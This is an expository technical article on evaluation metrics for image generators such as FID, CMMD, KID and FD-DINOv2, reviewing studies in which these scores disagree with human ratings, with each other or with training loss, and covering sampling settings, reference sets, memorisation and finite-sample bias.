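Jayasumana and colleagues made images worse on purpose and checked whether FID and CMMD got worse too. They started with images from Muse, a text-to-image model, and used a network called VQGAN to convert each image into a grid of codes called tokens. They then replaced each token with a random one with probability 0.2 and converted the tokens back into images. The damage was easy to see, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190.

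FID also fell at the first few levels of damage when the researchers distorted COCO photographs and compared them with the clean originals. Simpler kinds of damage do not cause this conflict. Heusel and colleagues found that FID rises with added noise and blur, and *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) reports that CMMD rises with noise, blur and JPEG compression.

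Another test compared the full Muse model with a version stopped early. The full model used 24 iterations to make a small image and 8 more to enlarge and refine it. The early-stopped version used 20 and 3. Both started from the same random seeds, so each pair of images had the same content. For each of the 1,633 prompts, three raters chose the better-looking image.

| | Full Muse | Stopped early |
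|---|---|---|
| Preferred by most raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID, KID and a variant of FID that corrects for sample size all ranked the two versions in the opposite order to the raters. Because the two versions shared seeds, a loss of variety is unlikely to explain the full model's worse FID. The main weakness is that the raters saw images for one set of prompts, while the researchers computed the distances from images for COCO captions.

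CMMD agreed with the raters. KID agreed with FID despite using a different formula, so the encoder is the more likely cause of the disagreement between FID and CMMD, as in the selection tests.

Jayasumana and colleagues found a smaller conflict between the two distances in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. While the images were still very noisy, both distances fell steadily. Over the last 5 of 100 steps, CMMD fell steadily, but FID rose in the last two.

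### The guidance scale

CMMD agreed with visible quality in all of those tests, but it does not always do so. One exception involves Stable Diffusion's guidance scale. At every step the network estimates the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and the sampling program combines the two estimates:

combined estimate = estimate without prompt + ω × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

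The number ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1, the program uses only the estimate made with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect and usually reduce variety.

In *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), Lee, Pak and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, to generate images for 30,000 COCO captions at seven guidance scales. They report FID, CMMD and ImageReward. ImageReward scores come from a network trained on human feedback to predict how much people will like an image for a given prompt, and higher scores are better.

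| Guidance scale | FID | CMMD | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.44 | 0.567 | −0.286 |
| 3.5 | 9.14 | 0.542 | −0.092 |
| 4.5 | 10.64 | 0.548 | 0.007 |
| 5.5 | 12.03 | 0.562 | 0.072 |
| 6.5 | 13.22 | 0.577 | 0.116 |
| 7.5 | 14.13 | 0.589 | 0.148 |
| 8.5 | 14.90 | 0.603 | 0.174 |

FID was best at the setting with the worst ImageReward, where sample images had degraded details or did not fully match their prompts. CMMD was best at the setting with the second-worst ImageReward. Each increase in the scale from 3.5 upwards raised ImageReward but worsened both distances, so the sign reversal occurred for CMMD as well as FID.

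Neither distance is necessarily wrong here. If stronger guidance reduces variety, a distance between distributions should reflect the loss, but ImageReward cannot because it scores each image separately. The researchers did not report recall for the seven settings, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise in FID comes from lost variety.

The choice of score can still decide which method ranks higher. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* also compares ways of generating images with less computation. One of them, Selective Guidance, had a better FID than the full procedure (12.90 against 14.13) but a worse ImageReward (−0.067 against 0.148). A developer who used FID alone would conclude that the shortcut improved the images. The scores disagreed less sharply for another shortcut, CFG-Cache, on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. CMMD improved from 0.811 to 0.753 and FID from 68.16 to 67.91,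 while ImageReward fell from 1.036 to 1.007. That test used only 1,000 images, too few for a dependable FID.

### Denoising steps

The number of denoising steps has a less obvious connection with variety than the guidance scale does. Using more steps reduces the numerical error in the path from noise to finished image. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* gives results for three step counts with the guidance scale fixed at 7.5:

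| Steps | FID | CMMD | ImageReward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.37 | 0.562 | 0.101 | 26.37 |
| 35 | 13.34 | 0.572 | 0.127 | 26.32 |
| 50 | 14.13 | 0.589 | 0.148 | 26.30 |

In this table, CMMD got worse as ImageReward improved, whereas Jayasumana and colleagues found that CMMD improved over the last iterations of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Importantly, they examined unfinished images that still contained noise, all from a single run of 100 iterations. The images in this table all come from completed runs.

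The CLIP score in the last column measures how well each image matches its prompt, and higher is better. With more steps, it fell slightly while ImageReward rose, so even two scores that grade images one at a time moved in opposite directions. ImageReward was trained on human feedback, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for human judgment, but the step experiments did not include human comparisons of the images. In the Muse study, people overwhelmingly preferred the more refined images, but Muse is a different kind of model and the difference between its two versions was larger.

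### How the reference set changes the result

Lee and Pak repeated the step experiment with six reference sets. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance scale of 7.5, with a fixed random seed for each prompt, and increased the number of steps from 15 to 50 in increments of five. At every setting they generated one image for each reference image, using its caption or class name as the prompt. ImageReward generally improved with more steps. FID fell for the two sets of faces, rose for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and hardly changed for MJHQ-30K.

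They then asked whether the shape of a reference set could predict the direction of the change. Their first measure, density, describes how tightly the reference embeddings crowd together:

density = average of −log(distance from a reference embedding to its 80th-nearest neighbour)

A higher value means closer neighbours. The values in the next table correspond to typical distances of about 10.6 for CelebA-HQ and 16.4 for Flickr30K.

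Their other measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions the embeddings spread over. It starts from the singular values of the matrix of centred embeddings, which give the amount of spread along each principal axis. With p_i for the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all,

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i log p_i )

If the embeddings spread equally along r axes and not at all along the others, the effective rank is r.

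| Reference set | Contents | Density | Effective rank | FID with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Celebrity faces | −2.36 | 1,220 | Falls |
| FFHQ | Faces | −2.48 | 1,243 | Falls |
| COCO | Everyday scenes | −2.67 | 1,337 | Rises |
| ImageNet | Objects and animals | −2.68 | 1,431 | Rises |
| MJHQ-30K | Output of Midjourney, an image generator | −2.74 | 1,341 | Nearly flat |
| Flickr30K | Everyday scenes | −2.80 | 1,341 | Rises |

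Lee and Pak fitted a straight line to FID against the number of steps for each set. A statistical test rejected the idea that all six lines had the same slope (p < 0.001). They then let the slope depend on density:

slope for a dataset = a + b × density + a remainder specific to that dataset

The share of the variation in slope that density explains is

1 − (variance of the remainders with density in the model) / (variance of the slopes without it)

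This came to 70.7%. In a separate model, effective rank explained 66.1%. The two shares overlap and can't be added, because the dense sets are also the ones with low effective rank. When Lee and Pak replaced the number of steps with ImageReward, the shares fell to 54.8% and 53.0%.

They repeated the step analysis with KID and FD-DINOv2, measuring density and effective rank in the same embedding space as each score.

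| Score | Variation in slope explained by density | Explained by effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 70.7% | 66.1% |
| KID | 76.3% | 59.6% |
| FD-DINOv2 | 82.7% | 83.7% |

The dependence on the reference set therefore survives a change of formula and a change of encoder. It can't be a peculiarity of Inception.

The evidence that density or effective rank causes the difference is much weaker. Each model uses 48 FID values, but these come from only six datasets, and shape varies by dataset. Much of the fit comes from the contrast between the two face sets and the other four. Within those four, neither measure predicts the result. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO and denser than Flickr30K, yet its FID stays nearly flat while theirs rises. Flickr30K and MJHQ-30K have the same effective rank but different slopes.

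Any other difference between the two face collections and the other four would explain the data about as well. For instance, only the face collections have machine-written captions. Lee and Pak point out that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be better at some subjects than at others. The experiment also doesn't vary the reference set alone, because changing the reference set changes the captions and therefore the generated images.

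A small theoretical model in the paper doesn't close the gap. It takes reference embeddings that follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 along r of D axes and 0 along the others, and adds noise with variance λ² along every axis to produce the generated embeddings. Their Fréchet distance is

FD = Dλ² + 2r(1 − √(1 + λ²)) ≈ (D − r)λ² for small λ

With D = 2,048 and the effective ranks above in place of r, the distance would respond about 25% less to noise for ImageNet than for CelebA-HQ, but it would always fall as the noise fell. The model can explain why the size of the response differs between datasets, but Lee and Pak acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce the change of sign.

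### Precision, recall and FID

Lee and Pak also measured precision and recall at each step count and calculated how closely FID followed each. The table gives R², the share of the variation in FID that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Reference set | Fit with precision | Fit with recall |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| FFHQ | 0.989 | 0.672 |
| COCO | 0.676 | 0.833 |
| ImageNet | 0.690 | 0.949 |
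| MJHQ-30K | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| Flickr30K | 0.314 | 0.850 |

FID followed precision more closely for the faces and recall more closely for COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K. Lee and Pak conclude that FID depends more on coverage than on the realism of individual images when the reference set is diverse. With such a set, FID can worsen while precision improves if recall declines.

Each fit uses only eight points, though, from a sweep in which several quantities change together. Two quantities that both change steadily with the number of steps will show a high R² even if neither affects the other. For ImageNet, FID fits both precision and recall fairly well. The fits are a clue to what drives FID, but splitting FID into parts shows this more directly.

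### The direction that carries most of the rise

Lee and Kim applied their directional Fréchet distance, which divides the total exactly among perpendicular directions, to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO. At 50 steps, FID was 14.6. One direction accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. An even split across all 2,048 directions would give each about 0.05%.

To find out what the top direction represented, Lee and Kim wrote opposing descriptions for 24 photographic concepts, such as a single clean subject versus a cluttered scene. For each concept, they used CLIP to select the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each description. They took the difference between the two groups' average Inception embeddings as the concept's direction, then approximated the top direction as a combination of a few concept directions. Composition simplicity had the largest weight, at 0.55, followed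 by depth of field at 0.12. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the top direction, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The generated images were toward the simple end of this direction. Their average was 0.69 standard deviations from that of the COCO photographs, compared with 0.58 at 15 steps. More steps moved the generated set further from COCO's cluttered scenes and toward simple pictures of single subjects.

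Lee and Kim kept the directions from the 50-step comparison fixed and measured how much of the change in FID came from each one. The top direction accounted for 66% of the net rise between 15 and 50 steps, and the next two for 3% and 2%. The combined contribution of the first 440 or so directions rose by 162% of the net change, while that of the remaining 1,600 fell by 62% of it, so FID rose on COCO even though the total over most directions improved. The top direction accounted for about 41% of the rise within the first 440.

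The name "composition simplicity" fits the top direction only roughly. When Lee and Kim measured the composition-simplicity direction by itself, it accounted for 10.9% of FID and 39% of the rise. The top direction is almost identical to the line between the real and generated means, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Any difference between two means lies along one line, so a drift in the mean always appears as a single important direction. FID rises mainly because the average generated embedding moves away from COCO's, and much of this movement resembles a change toward simpler pictures.

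With DINOv2 embeddings at 50 steps, the top direction again matched composition simplicity most closely, though more loosely (cosine similarity 0.41), and accounted for 14.0% of the distance. This supports calling the direction composition simplicity, but the check covers only one step count, so it doesn't test what drives the change.

The result also complicates the explanation based on recall. Much of the rise in FID comes from a shift in the average image, while a small loss of spread, about 1.5%, lowered FID in the remaining 1,600 directions. The two findings are compatible, because recall can fall when the whole generated set moves away from part of the real set, even without a loss of variety.

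### Why the sign depends on the reference

Lee and Kim's analysis of the same six reference sets suggests a simpler explanation than density. In all six comparisons, more steps moved the average generated embedding in a similar direction, with cosine similarities between 0.52 and 0.88. The effect on FID then depends on where the reference set lies. If δ is the gap μ_r − μ_g, and the generated mean moves by h, the first term of the Fréchet formula becomes

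‖δ − h‖² = ‖δ‖² − 2δ·h + ‖h‖²

A small movement h lowers this value if h points toward the reference mean (δ·h is positive) and raises it if h points away.

The generated mean moved away from the reference for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and this outweighed improvements in other directions. It moved closer for the face sets, where FID also improved in many other directions. It moved away for MJHQ-30K, but improvements in other directions cancelled the effect. A curated portrait usually has one clear subject, so a drift toward simple compositions would plausibly bring the generated images closer to the face sets.

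On this account, density and effective rank may predict the sign only because collections of single-subject pictures tend to be compact. A compact reference set of cluttered scenes would test this. With more steps, FID should fall if density itself matters and rise if the position of the mean matters.

Lee and Kim did not test Muse, but the same idea might explain some of the Muse results, because damaging an overly clean image could move its embedding closer to those of COCO's more cluttered photographs. It doesn't easily explain why FID fell when Jayasumana and colleagues damaged COCO photographs, which already had the right amount of clutter.

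*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* and both papers on the number of steps share a first author, Yunghee Lee, and all three use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than three independent replications would be. The Muse experiments come from a separate group and use a different kind of model, so sign reversal is unlikely to be specific to Stable Diffusion.

### Sampling steps and training steps

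The sampling experiments show that the scores can conflict on real images, but not how often they will conflict when comparing two checkpoints from an ordinary training run. A sampling step removes noise from one image without changing the network's weights, whereas a training step changes the weights and therefore everything the generator can produce. Early in training, sharpness, shapes and variety may all improve together, and then every reasonable distance should fall.

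Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that FID appears "highly dependable" for following a single training run, and that when tuning a model's settings improves FID, the images generally seem to get better too. They expect trouble mainly in comparisons between different architectures or training methods. They base this on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models between them, not on a controlled test. But the guidance scale is also a setting that developers tune, and for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, the scale with the lowest FID had the worst ImageReward of the seven tested.

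Sampling settings can also distort a comparison of checkpoints. With the same weights, lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 2.5 cut FID from 14.13 to 8.44. A developer who evaluates two checkpoints at different guidance scales could mistake the effect of the setting for progress in training.

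## Ordinary training runs measured checkpoint by checkpoint

The developers Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consulted in 2022 considered FID highly reliable within a single training run. Published training curves mostly support this view for the early part of a run, but later FID often diverges from other measurements.

Most generators aren't trained to reduce FID. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and a GAN's generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. FID is computed only when someone evaluates a checkpoint. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, can improve without FID improving, and vice versa.

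### What a diffusion loss measures

During training, a diffusion model receives a real image with random noise added and estimates that noise. The loss is the average squared error of the estimate. Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so even a perfect network makes errors, and the loss has two parts:

loss = error that no network could avoid + squared gap between the network's estimate and the best possible one

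Only the gap depends on the network, and late in training it can be much smaller than the unavoidable error. Suppose the unavoidable error is 0.027 and the gap shrinks from 0.002 to 0.001. The gap has halved, but the loss has only fallen from 0.029 to 0.028, which looks flat on a chart.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, followed one model for 200,000 training iterations. Its loss on held-out validation images dropped sharply and then stagnated, while FID kept improving. The two curves need not conflict. If most of the loss is unavoidable error, the rest could keep shrinking as FID improves while the total barely changes.

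The same researchers also tested a change that should lower the loss. They trained five models on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and averaged the five estimates at every denoising step. For squared errors,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance among the five estimates

so averaging helps wherever the models disagree. The loss fell by a little over 1%, but FID did not improve. The researchers computed FID and KID from 10,000 images.

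| CIFAR-10 | Loss | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five models' results | 0.0284 | 4.79 | 0.0008 |
| Best single model | 0.0282 | 4.65 | 0.0006 |
| Estimates averaged at every step | 0.0280 | 4.98 | 0.0007 |
| One model picked at random for each image | – | 4.93 | 0.0008 |

The experiment shows fairly well that a better loss did not bring a better FID, but it is weaker evidence that FID got worse, rising from 4.79 to 4.98. The last row gives the FID of a mixture, made by picking one of the five models at random for each image. The exact Fréchet distance of a mixture can't exceed the average distance of its members, because moving each member's share along that member's own optimal route already gives a distance no greater than the average. The mixture's measured FID was nevertheless 0.14 above the average. That excess is presumably sampling error, and it is nearly as large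 as the 0.19 rise.

Averaging two models lowered the loss at every stage of training. It lowered FID while the models were still weak but raised FID once they were well trained.

A likely reason for the mismatch is that the loss measures one estimate at a time, on a real image with noise added. But to generate an image, the network works on its own output over many steps. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023) write in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* that faint details predicted throughout this chain determine the final quality, and that small mistakes can snowball. Razafindralambo and colleagues made such mistakes deliberately by adding a small random vector to the network's output at each step. When these perturbations changed the loss about as much as averaging does, FID varied widely and erratically.

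FID and KID alone can't separate fidelity from coverage here, except in one case. On FFHQ faces, a random mixture of four models reached an FID of 20.36, against 24.20 for the average model and 21.7 for the best one. Every image in the mixture came from one of those four models, so the images were on average no better than the models' own. The improvement therefore comes from the set as a whole, either because it was more varied or because the models' biases partly cancelled.

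### A validation loss that turns upward

Unlike a flat validation loss, a rising one means the network's estimates for unseen images are getting worse, because the unavoidable error stays the same.

*Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan, 2026) trained a generative model on 28,000 small greyscale images of marine plankton, 400 from each of 70 classes, for 250 epochs (passes through the training set). The validation loss reached its minimum near epoch 100 and then rose slowly, while the FID between 10,000 generated images and the validation set kept improving.

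The researchers wanted the network mainly for its internal features. They froze it and trained a linear classifier to name the class of real plankton images from the network's activations. The classifier was right 92.4% of the time with the checkpoint that had the lowest validation loss, and 88.1% of the time with a later checkpoint that had a better FID. The test set held up to 3,500 images, so a four-point gap is too large to come from the choice of test images, though a second training run could give a different gap.

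Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues attribute the falling FID to the similarity between their training and validation images, since a model that memorises the training images also moves closer to a similar validation set. They add that the generated images improved, but they infer this from FID and report no separate measure of fidelity or coverage. The fall could reflect sharper images of plankton, a better balance of classes, or near-copies of training images. Classifier accuracy doesn't show which of these happened either, because a network can generate good images even when its activations are poor for telling species apart.

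In this run, the checkpoint with the lowest FID was the wrong place to stop for a developer who wants features. We don't know whether it was also wrong for someone who wants pictures of plankton.

### When the model begins to copy

Copying can be tested directly. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained diffusion models with about 500 million weights on four subsets of CIFAR-10, ranging from 2,048 to 16,384 images. At regular checkpoints they generated 32,768 images and found the two training images closest to each one in pixel values. They counted a generated image as a copy if

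(distance to the nearest training image) / (distance to the second nearest) < 1/3

A new image is usually about equally far from its two nearest neighbours, while a copy lies almost on top of one of them.

The training loss and the validation loss fell together at first and then separated, and copies began to appear around then. For the model trained on 16,384 images, FID fell to 5.4 near the separation, when none of the generated images counted as copies, and then rose as training continued.

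FID could register this only because the researchers compared the output with all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 27% of which were in the model's training set. Had they used only the training images as the reference, perfect copying would have brought FID close to zero.

Favero and colleagues plausibly attribute the rise to a loss of diversity relative to the full collection, but copying alone would not produce the rise in this case. A model that reproduced all 16,384 training images equally often would have a good FID if those images were a random subset of the 60,000, because they would then be a representative sample. Chen compared two sets of 25,000 real CIFAR-10 embeddings and got an FID of 1.99. Sampling error in FID is roughly inversely proportional to sample size, so such a model should score between 1 and 2, well below 5.4.

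The actual model was also far from pure copying. Even at the end of training, only about 1% of its images met the definition of a copy, whereas models trained on smaller subsets reached 100%. Something else must have raised FID, such as images drifting towards certain training examples without becoming copies, or a growing imbalance in which examples the images resembled. Measuring precision and recall at each checkpoint would help to distinguish these explanations. The curve shows that FID was lowest when copying began, but not that FID detects copying.

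The plankton run seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 run, since its FID kept falling after the two losses had separated. Training length may explain part of the difference, because the plankton model made 250 passes through its training set and the CIFAR-10 model made 2,048. The plankton model's FID might have risen with more training. It might also never have risen, because plankton images within a class vary little and even a model that had memorised them would match the validation set well.

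Favero and colleagues also found that copying starts later in proportion to the size of the training set. In their explanation, the network takes about the same time to learn the general pattern of the data however many examples there are. To memorise, it must also learn a separate small correction around each training image, which pulls slightly noisy versions of the image back to it. Each image contributes only a small share of the loss, which shrinks as the set grows, so these corrections take longer to learn. The researchers derive this for a simplified class of models and confirm the proportional delay in experiments with image and text generators.

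This gives a way to choose a stopping point without FID. The onset was estimated from the gap between training and validation loss on sets of up to 2,048 images, then extrapolated to 16,384 images. The prediction was within 12% of the measured value.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model had learned something general before it began copying. They trained two models on sets of 2,048 celebrity faces with no images in common, then generated faces from both, starting from the same random noise. The two models produced nearly identical faces until copying began. After that, each model's faces moved towards its own training set.

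### Worsening FID, rising coverage

*TraceDiffusion* (Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues, 2026), a project on privacy, provides the clearest case of FID and a coverage measure disagreeing within one run. The researchers trained two diffusion models on faces, one given a description of attributes such as hair colour and age, and the other a description of a person's identity. They evaluated both at eight checkpoints between 5,000 and 189,000 steps, with 20,000 images each time.

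Besides FID, they computed the image retrieval score (IRS), which uses SwAV embeddings to estimate the share of real training images that are the nearest neighbour of some generated image. A higher IRS means better coverage.

| | Attribute model | Identity model |
|---|---|---|
| FID at the start of the series | 8.22 | 8.55 |
| Lowest FID, near 52,000 steps | 6.66 | 6.67 |
| Highest IRS | 0.744, at 157,000 steps | 0.747, near 52,000 steps |

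FID got steadily worse for both models after about 52,000 steps. For the identity model, IRS peaked at the same checkpoint, so stopping there is best by both measures. But for the attribute model, IRS peaked 105,000 steps later.

IRS also has a weakness, because a model that copied its training images would retrieve many of them. Copying is unlikely to explain the attribute model's IRS, however. Dombrowski and colleagues used a separate network to compare the finished model's output with every training image. When generation started from random noise, 0.7% of the faces matched the person whose attributes the model had received, and 4.0% matched some other person in the training set. Real photographs of people outside the training set produced false matches 5.4% of the time. The identity model reproduced the person it had received in 27% of its images.

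The researchers interpreted the attribute model's curves as showing growing diversity and declining fidelity. IRS supports the claim about diversity. They inferred the decline in fidelity from FID, which doesn't measure fidelity separately, and their own images suggest that fidelity improved. They generated the same faces at all eight checkpoints with a fixed random seed. Each face's general appearance was set by about 10,000 steps, and later training added finer texture and sharpness. If sharpness and coverage both improved, the rise in FID needs another explanation. The average embedding may have drifted away from the real one, as it did when Stable Diffusion used more denoising steps on COCO prompts, but nobody has checked this for TraceDiffusion.

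FID and IRS also use different encoders, Inception and SwAV respectively, so part of their disagreement may come from what each network encodes rather than from the difference between a distance and a coverage estimate.

Dombrowski and colleagues kept the last checkpoint, despite its worse FID, because the match between the requested attributes and the generated faces was still improving. They ran the competing methods at the training length that gave the best FID. Their results table therefore puts their own model at a disadvantage on FID, and a reader who looked only at that column would underrate the model.

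### One run, two encoders

Changing the encoder can also change which version of a model scores best among versions from the same training run. Diffusion models usually generate images with a running average of the network's weights, because the weights at any single step are noisy. A longer average draws more on weights from earlier in the run, so choosing its length is similar to choosing a checkpoint.

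Developers normally have to fix the averaging length before training. Karras and colleagues found a way to store snapshots during the run and reconstruct an average of any length afterwards, so they could score many versions of one model without retraining it. For an ImageNet generator at a guidance scale of 1.4, the best averaging length was 2% of the training time by FID and 14% by FD-DINOv2. The best guidance scale was 1.4 by FID and 1.9 by FD-DINOv2.

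Tuning by FID leads to a short weight average and mild guidance, while tuning by FD-DINOv2 leads to a different network from the same run and stronger guidance. If a paper reports the best FID and the best FD-DINOv2 for "the model", the two figures may come from different sets of weights.

Other researchers have found the same difference in guidance. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) tuned three guidance methods separately for each distance. With all three, the settings that minimised FD-DINOv2 applied much more guidance than those that minimised FID. FD-DINOv2 may penalise the variety lost to stronger guidance less than FID does, or reward the clearer content more. Measuring precision and recall across the same range of settings would show which explanation is right, which the optimal settings alone can't do.

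The timing of guidance can also affect whether the two metrics agree. *DogFit* (2025) adapts a pretrained diffusion model to a new collection of images, such as cars, and builds guidance into that training. Delaying guidance until the model had stabilised improved both FID and FD-DINOv2. Restricting guidance to the later denoising steps improved FID but did little or nothing for FD-DINOv2 in most collections. The paper attributes this to FD-DINOv2 depending more on whether the content fits the new collection, which may require guidance throughout denoising. That fits the general idea that early steps settle the layout of an image and late steps add detail, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

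The two distances sometimes agree. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) took two small ImageNet models that differed only in their training seed and pushed each one's estimate away from the other's. With short weight averages, this improved both FID and FD-DINOv2, whichever model was the starting point. For one of the models, the best improvement in FID was 0.8 at an averaging length of 3.5%, fell to 0.4 at 5%, and disappeared at 10%. The paper suggests that the method works on random variation left over from training, which a longer average already smooths out. Indeed, the guided models with short averages never did better than the plain models with long ones.

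These comparisons all vary either the settings of a trained model or the way it was trained. They show that FID and FD-DINOv2 can favour different versions of one model, but not how the two distances changed from one checkpoint to the next. To find out, a developer would have to save the generated images or the weights at each checkpoint and embed the same images with both encoders.

### Stopping at the lowest FID

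Many developers evaluate every checkpoint and keep the one with the lowest FID. For GANs, this choice can depend heavily on coverage. In their 2019 paper on precision and recall, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed both measures for snapshots from StyleGAN's training. The snapshots were scattered over a wide range of trade-offs, some with higher precision and others with higher recall, rather than improving steadily.

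When this happens, there is often no single best checkpoint. Some checkpoints can be ruled out because another has both higher precision and higher recall. The rest form a Pareto frontier, along which higher precision means lower recall. FID was lower for the checkpoints with high recall than for those with high precision, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest FID would have chosen variety over realism, perhaps without realizing it.

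The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed the training set-up. StyleGAN's discriminator has a layer that helps it detect when the images in a batch are too similar, which pushes the generator towards variety. Removing this layer raised precision considerably but lowered recall, and the resulting configuration had a worse FID than the high-recall ones. An application that shows users one face at a time might still do better with this configuration.

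This evidence separates fidelity from coverage more directly than the diffusion runs do, but it relies on nearest-neighbour estimates in an image classifier's embedding space. It also comes from a GAN, whose generator and discriminator keep changing in response to each other. There is less reason to expect such wandering from a diffusion model with averaged weights. TraceDiffusion's FID, which falls smoothly and then rises, is more typical of the other diffusion studies.

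Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also report that StyleGAN's FID often varied by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations, which for a model with an FID of 5 means a range from 4.3 to 5.7. By comparison, the attribute model's FID in TraceDiffusion fell by 19% over its whole improving phase. With fluctuations of that size, the lowest FID in a series of checkpoints is partly due to luck, and a small difference between two neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

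## Repeated runs: how much of a change is chance

Scoring the same network twice, with new images each time, gives two slightly different FIDs. Retraining the model from a different random start changes the FID more. Other distances have the same kinds of noise, so an apparent conflict between two training curves means little unless both move by more than chance would produce. FID also has an upward bias, which repeated measurement doesn't reveal because it raises every result.

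### Finite-sample bias

A perfect generator would have a true FID of zero. Any finite set of its images would still have a slightly wrong mean and covariance, and because FID can't be negative, these errors could only raise the measured FID.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derive the size of the excess for generators in general. FID is a smooth, curved function G of quantities estimated from samples. If an estimate of the quantity I is off by a random amount ξ, then

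G(I + ξ) ≈ G(I) + ξG′(I) + ½ξ²G″(I)

Over many samplings, ξ averages to zero and the middle term disappears. The last term stays, because ξ² is never negative. The average of ξ² is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of generated images, so

average measured FID = true FID + K/N + smaller terms

K depends on the generator, partly because sampling error in the generated mean adds Tr(S_g)/N to the distance, according to a formula from Bińkowski and colleagues. This term is the total variance of the generated embeddings divided by the number of images, so it is larger for a more varied generator. They also show that, in one dimension, a generator whose standard deviation is slightly too small gets a better average score than a perfect one. The same effect may explain why Chen's FID was slightly lower for real embeddings shrunk to 0.9 times their spread.

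Because K differs between generators, using the same N for both doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with identical architectures and found that which one had the better FID depended on the number of images. Bińkowski and colleagues simulated a case with 2,048 coordinates, for which they could calculate the true distances.

| | True distance | Measured, N = 50,000 | Measured, N = 100,000 |
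|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 1,123.0 | 1,133.7 | 1,128.0 |
| Generator 2 | 1,114.8 | 1,136.2 | 1,126.4 |

Generator 2 is closer to the reference, but with 50,000 samples it scored worse in all 100 trials, which shows that a wrong ranking can be perfectly repeatable. With 100,000 samples it scored better in all 100. The case is deliberately difficult, since the true gap is under 1% and the distances are far larger than those of a good image model.

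Chong and Forsyth's remedy is FID-infinity. If the excess is K/N, a plot of FID against 1/N is a straight line, and its value at 1/N = 0 estimates the FID for unlimited samples. With two sample sizes, N and 2N, that estimate is twice the FID at 2N minus the FID at N. Applied to the table, this gives 1,122.3 for generator 1 and 1,116.6 for generator 2, which ranks them correctly. The full procedure embeds 50,000 images, computes FID on 15 random subsets of 5,000 to 50,000 images, and fits a line. To test it, Chong and Forsyth used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions were close to the measured values.

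The correction can only be approximate, because no estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution, as Bińkowski and colleagues prove. They consider a mixture that draws from one distribution with probability α and from another otherwise. The average of any estimator based on n samples is then a polynomial in α. The true FID contains a standard deviation, which is the square root of a quadratic in α and generally not a polynomial, so the estimator's average can't equal the true FID for every α.

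*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) extends FID-infinity's straight-line fit to higher-order curves. With 10,000 images, one version is as accurate as FID-infinity with 50,000. The paper also proves that the bias of the ordinary calculation can grow with the square of the number of embedding coordinates, so bias is a bigger concern for encoders with long embeddings.

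### Real photographs with an FID of 4.13

Vashist and colleagues scored random subsets of ImageNet's training photographs against the full training set of about 1.2 million.

| Photographs in the subset | FID | FID × number of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 41,300 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 41,100 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 42,500 |

The last column is nearly constant, as the K/N rule predicts. A straight line through the first and last results reaches 0.03 at 1/N = 0, so almost all of the 4.13 is sampling bias. Vashist and colleagues take the low scores as a warning that a small subset can get a good FID without covering the data. The warning is fair, but a random subset is representative of the data, and these scores mainly measure the bias.

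They also help interpret the FID of 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured between ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and its training photographs. If the two calculations used comparable software, any random set of that size would score about half of the 1.68.

FID at a fixed N can still rank two generators correctly when the gap between them is large, because the bias changes a ranking only when the difference in K/N is bigger than the difference in true FID. Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that nobody should compare generators this way is therefore too strong for large gaps. Two neighbouring checkpoints of one run probably have similar values of K, so most of the bias should cancel, though less of it will if the generator's variety changes between them.

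### Resizing and compression

Image processing can shift FID without any change to the generator. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the software first resizes every image to that size. Shrinking an image properly means blurring it first, with more blur for a larger reduction. Otherwise fine detail turns into jagged false patterns, called aliasing. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that two widely used FID programs, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow, did not adjust the blur to the size of the reduction.

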